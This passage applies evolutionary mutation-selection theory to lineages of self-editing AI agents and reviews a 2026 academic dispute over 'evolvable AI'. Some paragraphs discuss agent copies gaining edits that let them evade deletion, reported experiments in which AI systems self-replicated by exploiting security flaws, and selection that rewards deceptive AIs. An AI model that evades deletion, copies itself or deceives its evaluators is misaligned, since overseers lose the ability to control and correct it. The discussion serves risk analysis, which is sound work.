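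To use the formula we need to know how the sizes of beneficial effects are distributed. The leading theory comes from the biologists John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr. It starts from an organism that is already fit, because its ancestors survived many rounds of selection. Only a few of the possible mutants are fitter still, and these lie in the extreme upper tail of the distribution of fitness. As *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* explains, a branch of statistics called extreme value theory shows that such tails have nearly the same shape for most familiar distributions, including the bell curve. That shape is exponential:

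P(gain larger than s) = e^(−s/m)

where m is the average gain. If m is 2%, then 37% of beneficial mutations gain more than 2%, 14% gain more than 4%, and 5% gain more than 6%.

For an exponential distribution the average of s² is 2m², so the speed becomes 4 × N × U × p × m². An editor whose edits help 0.1% of the time, with an average gain of 5%, therefore improves a lineage ten times as fast as one whose edits help 1% of the time with an average gain of 0.5%. Only 5% of improvements are more than three times the average size, but they contribute about 42% of the speed.

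Experiments on fit organisms mostly support this shape. *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme* cites several experiments that confirmed it and one that found a different curve. But a good fit doesn't prove the theory. Barlukova and Rouzine (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect*, showed that large populations with many competing mutations end up with exponentially distributed effects whatever distribution they start with.

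The tail of the distribution also affects how the size of gains changes as a lineage adapts. *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects* (John and Seetharaman, 2016) reports simulations in which successive gains stayed about the same size if the distribution was exponential, shrank if it had an upper limit, and grew if it had a heavier tail. The simulated landscapes were extremely rugged, with each version's fitness unrelated to that of its neighbours, so real agents may behave differently.

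The assumption that the parent is well adapted often fails for agents. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* notes that when the parent is poorly adapted, many mutations help, they no longer come only from the tail of the fitness distribution, and their effects may not follow an exponential distribution. Carelessly written prompts and programs that fail to compile are both poorly adapted parents. A single repair to such a program can gain far more than a curve fitted to ordinary improvements would predict.

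### When improvements compete

At p = 0.01, a new surviving improvement arises every 10 generations in the example, but each needs about 140 generations to reach half the population, so several spread at once in different copies. Without a way to combine them, most die out as copies with other improvements spread, and the lineage accumulates improvements more slowly than one every 10 generations.

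*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* describes an experiment in which one mutation gave *E. coli* an advantage of about 9.4% over their ancestor. Their advantage over the other bacteria alive at the time was much smaller, because many of those had acquired improvements of their own.

In this regime the leading version matters most, since an improvement that arises in a weaker version usually arrives too late. *Beneficial mutation-selection dynamics in finite asexual populations* calculates speed as the gain from one improvement divided by the time until the fittest group establishes the next. A formula by Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher, which *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* applies to organisms made of separate modules, puts the speed at roughly

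speed = s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/Up)] / [ln(s/Up)]²

Here p appears only inside logarithms. With a million copies, and again with U = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the lineage gains one improvement about every 110 generations if p is 0.0001 and one every 17 if p is 0.01. A hundredfold increase in p therefore makes adaptation only about six times as fast. Similarly, at p = 0.0001, a thousandfold increase in copies, from 1,000 to a million, makes adaptation only about nine times as fast.

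Recombination lets bacteria escape some of this competition by combining improvements from different cells in one genome. Developers of AI agents have better options, such as copying a prompt from one version and a tool from another, or merging two sets of weights. Fewer improvements are then lost, so p again has a larger effect on the speed of adaptation.

### Is the beneficial fraction the key unknown?

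Measured values of the beneficial fraction vary widely. Blind edits fixed some real software bugs only once in 13,000 attempts, while about 27% of the language models' edits in MadEvolve helped. The second rate is about 3,500 times the first, enough to shorten a wait of nearly ten years to a day. Few other terms in the formula are this uncertain for a given lineage, because an observer can count copies and edits.

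p matters most when people delete every copy of an agent except those with an edit that lets them evade deletion. Such an edit has an enormous advantage, so it needs little luck or time to spread. Whether the lineage survives depends almost entirely on whether the edit appears before the last copy is gone, and so on N × U × p, where p is now the share of edits that let a copy evade deletion. Bacteria under antibiotics are in the same position. The studies described so far measured how often edits improve scores on programming, mathematics and similar tasks, but none measured this share.

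Much of the range in p, however, reflects what each experiment counted as an improvement. Suppose 1% of edits gain 5% and another 20% gain 0.1%. An experiment sensitive enough to detect both kinds would find a beneficial fraction of 21%, while one that misses the small gains would find 1%. Yet in the formula without competition, the small gains raise the speed by less than 1%. Measuring p is therefore of little use for predicting speed without the sizes of the gains, and most of the AI studies report only one or the other.

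The beneficial fraction p changes with the editor and the size of the edit, and it falls as the agent improves, so no single experiment can settle its value. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 possible edits help an agent, and each can help only once. In the lineage of 1,000 copies, the first improvement takes about 20 generations and the last takes about 1,000. Collecting half of them takes about 680 generations and collecting all 50 takes about 4,500, whereas a forecast that kept p at its initial value would predict 1,000 for all 50. New beneficial edits may become possible along the way, as they did in bacteria, so p may fall more slowly than in this example.

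Sometimes other factors limit adaptation more than p does. If copying is exact and nobody edits the copies, U is zero and there are no beneficial edits, whatever p is. Raising U speeds up adaptation only until harmful edits accumulate faster than selection removes them, which led to mutational meltdown in Hintze's small populations. A population that averages the differences between its members' weights can improve even when p is close to zero.

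Poor tests can also cancel the benefit of a high p. Suppose 1% of edits improve an agent by 5%, and the test passes 80% of these. It also passes 5% of the others, which on average make the agent 1% worse. Out of 1,000 edits, the developer adopts 8 improvements that add 40 points in total and about 50 bad edits that subtract 50, so the agent gets worse. Doubling p would turn this into a gain of about 31 points. Cutting false passes from 5% to 0.5% would instead produce a gain of about 35, and a developer can usually do that by retesting the edits that pass on fresh tasks.

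### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in such environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In a PNAS commentary that July, *Domesticated, not feral*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the three overstate how close it is.

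Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI lineages need not wait for chance improvements. Agents could pass on what they have learned and, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, could even improve themselves "by design". The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists the routes they describe, including small add-on sets of weights, merged models and inherited weights, all of which preserve or recombine useful changes. A language model could also work out what functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find public code that provides them, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) summarises the argument. Bacteria similarly pick up resistance genes from unrelated species.

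Such an editor raises p in the formulas. It also raises s, because borrowed code already works. Merging also reduces the competition between improvements. Experiments with language models as editors support the claim about p for code, where their edits helped far more often than blind ones when an improvement needed several changes at once. No experiment has measured whether a model is equally good at finding edits that help it spread.

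*The Selfish Machine?*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Friederich that the three were partly answering, asks where the mutations would come from. Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, and digital copying may be too exact. The paper argues that most computer viruses are at best a marginal case of evolution because they spread without any source of variation. The changes AI systems do undergo are often large and deliberately designed, and developers share improvements so freely across lineages that it is hard to say which lineages are competing with each other.

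They are right that copying errors would contribute almost nothing to U, but edits can reach a lineage in other ways. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. If copies of such an agent inherit these files, every copy may carry several edits.

In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) rely partly on experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. The experiments show that N in the formula could grow without human help, but not that the copies would differ, so they answer only half of Boudry's objection.

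Both sides expect variation to come from intelligent design more than from accidents. Müller and colleagues conclude that an AI lineage would adapt faster than any organism, while Boudry and Friederich conclude that it would hardly be Darwinian at all. Boudry and Friederich also consider the source of variation less important than who does the selecting. Dogs descend from randomly mutating animals, yet many breeds are docile because breeders removed the aggressive animals. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that whether evolution produces selfish systems depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

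Müller and colleagues give two reasons why AI breeders might fail where dog breeders succeeded. First, developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help them escape, whereas a trait such as milk yield does not help a cow escape. Second, AI breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour in tests, which may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits without understanding their genetics. This is a fair answer to the second reason but does not address the first.

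Boudry also suggests that natural selection might create AI systems with drives of their own after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". That may be a reasonable guess for blind edits. At p = 0.0001, the lineage of 1,000 copies would collect about 1,000 improvements in a million generations. A lineage that tests 100 edits per generation, 1% of which help, would collect as many in 1,000 generations. So Boudry's figure offers little reassurance if a language model makes the edits, although such a lineage might not develop the same drives as one that evolved through blind edits.

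Rana and Singh propose that regulators check AI deployments for five properties, including replication, inheritance and "mechanisms for variation" such as rewriting or merging. These checks would show whether a system can evolve. To estimate how fast it would evolve, regulators would also need the number of edits per copy, the share that help and the size of the gains.

### Models of blind and directed evolution

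Two mathematical models from 2026 compare blind evolution with evolution that agents direct themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, imagine agents that must choose between two actions when only one of them will succeed in each generation. Agents that choose wrongly leave no offspring. If one action succeeds 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage is the one in which 80% of agents choose it, since a lineage that always made the same choice would eventually die out. The authors measure how badly a lineage is adapted by the growth it loses compared with this ideal:

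loss = a × ln(a/f) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − f)]

Here a is the probability that the first action succeeds and f is the share of agents that choose it. With a = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the loss is 0.19, so the ideal lineage gains about 21% on the other in a typical generation.

They then change the environment and compare three ways of adapting. In blind evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and the better lineage spreads. In the second, agents also learn and pass on what they learned. In the third, each agent generates several variants of itself, keeps the best and decides how many to try. If learning works well enough, the third is fastest and blind evolution is slowest.

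Lo and Zhao prove that blind adaptation can take arbitrarily long if agents with the right behaviour are rare at the start. But in their model, rarity adds little delay. At a loss of 0.19, a lineage that starts at one in a million draws level with its rival after about 72 generations, and one that starts at one in a trillion does so after about 143. The waits in the earlier examples are long because a population of 1,000 has no member of a type that occurs once in a million, so it must wait for an edit to create one. The blind version of the model leaves out this wait because it includes no new edits.

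The model also shows diminishing returns from trying more variants. In the most favourable case, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. On harder problems, the benefit approaches a ceiling. If the agents score variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

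*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a model in which each AI designs its successors, which may have little in common with it, and people decide how much computing power each AI gets. Harris points out that nearly all of the programs that fit in a terabyte of memory would crash or run forever. That is true of programs drawn at random, but it is weak evidence about small edits to a working program, since often about a third of those are neutral.

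Harris begins with a standard result, the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from that of edits:

change in average fitness = (variance of fitness / average fitness) + average change caused by edits

The first term is never negative, but the second usually is. Suppose average fitness is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that selection adds 0.01 per generation. If one copy in ten receives an edit and the average edit lowers fitness by 34%, as in the example of 100 offspring at the start, edits subtract 0.034 and average fitness falls. The beneficial fraction alone therefore does not determine whether a population will improve.

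The same problem can arise when AIs design their successors. Harris proves that fitness need not rise and can even fall towards zero, because a successful program may design poor descendants. Fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every AI has some fixed chance of producing an exact, "locked" copy of itself. Making some exact copies therefore makes it harder for a lineage to lose its gains, although a lineage that makes only exact copies cannot improve.

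Harris's model is also relevant to Boudry's argument, because people do all the selecting in the model. If they reward both real usefulness and the appearance of usefulness, AIs evolve to be both useful and deceptive, so controlling reproduction is not enough when the selectors are easy to fool. Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective task instead of human judgement. This would help only if the task measures what people want. Lo and Zhao's agents also had an exact score to follow, and following it led them to the wrong behaviour faster.
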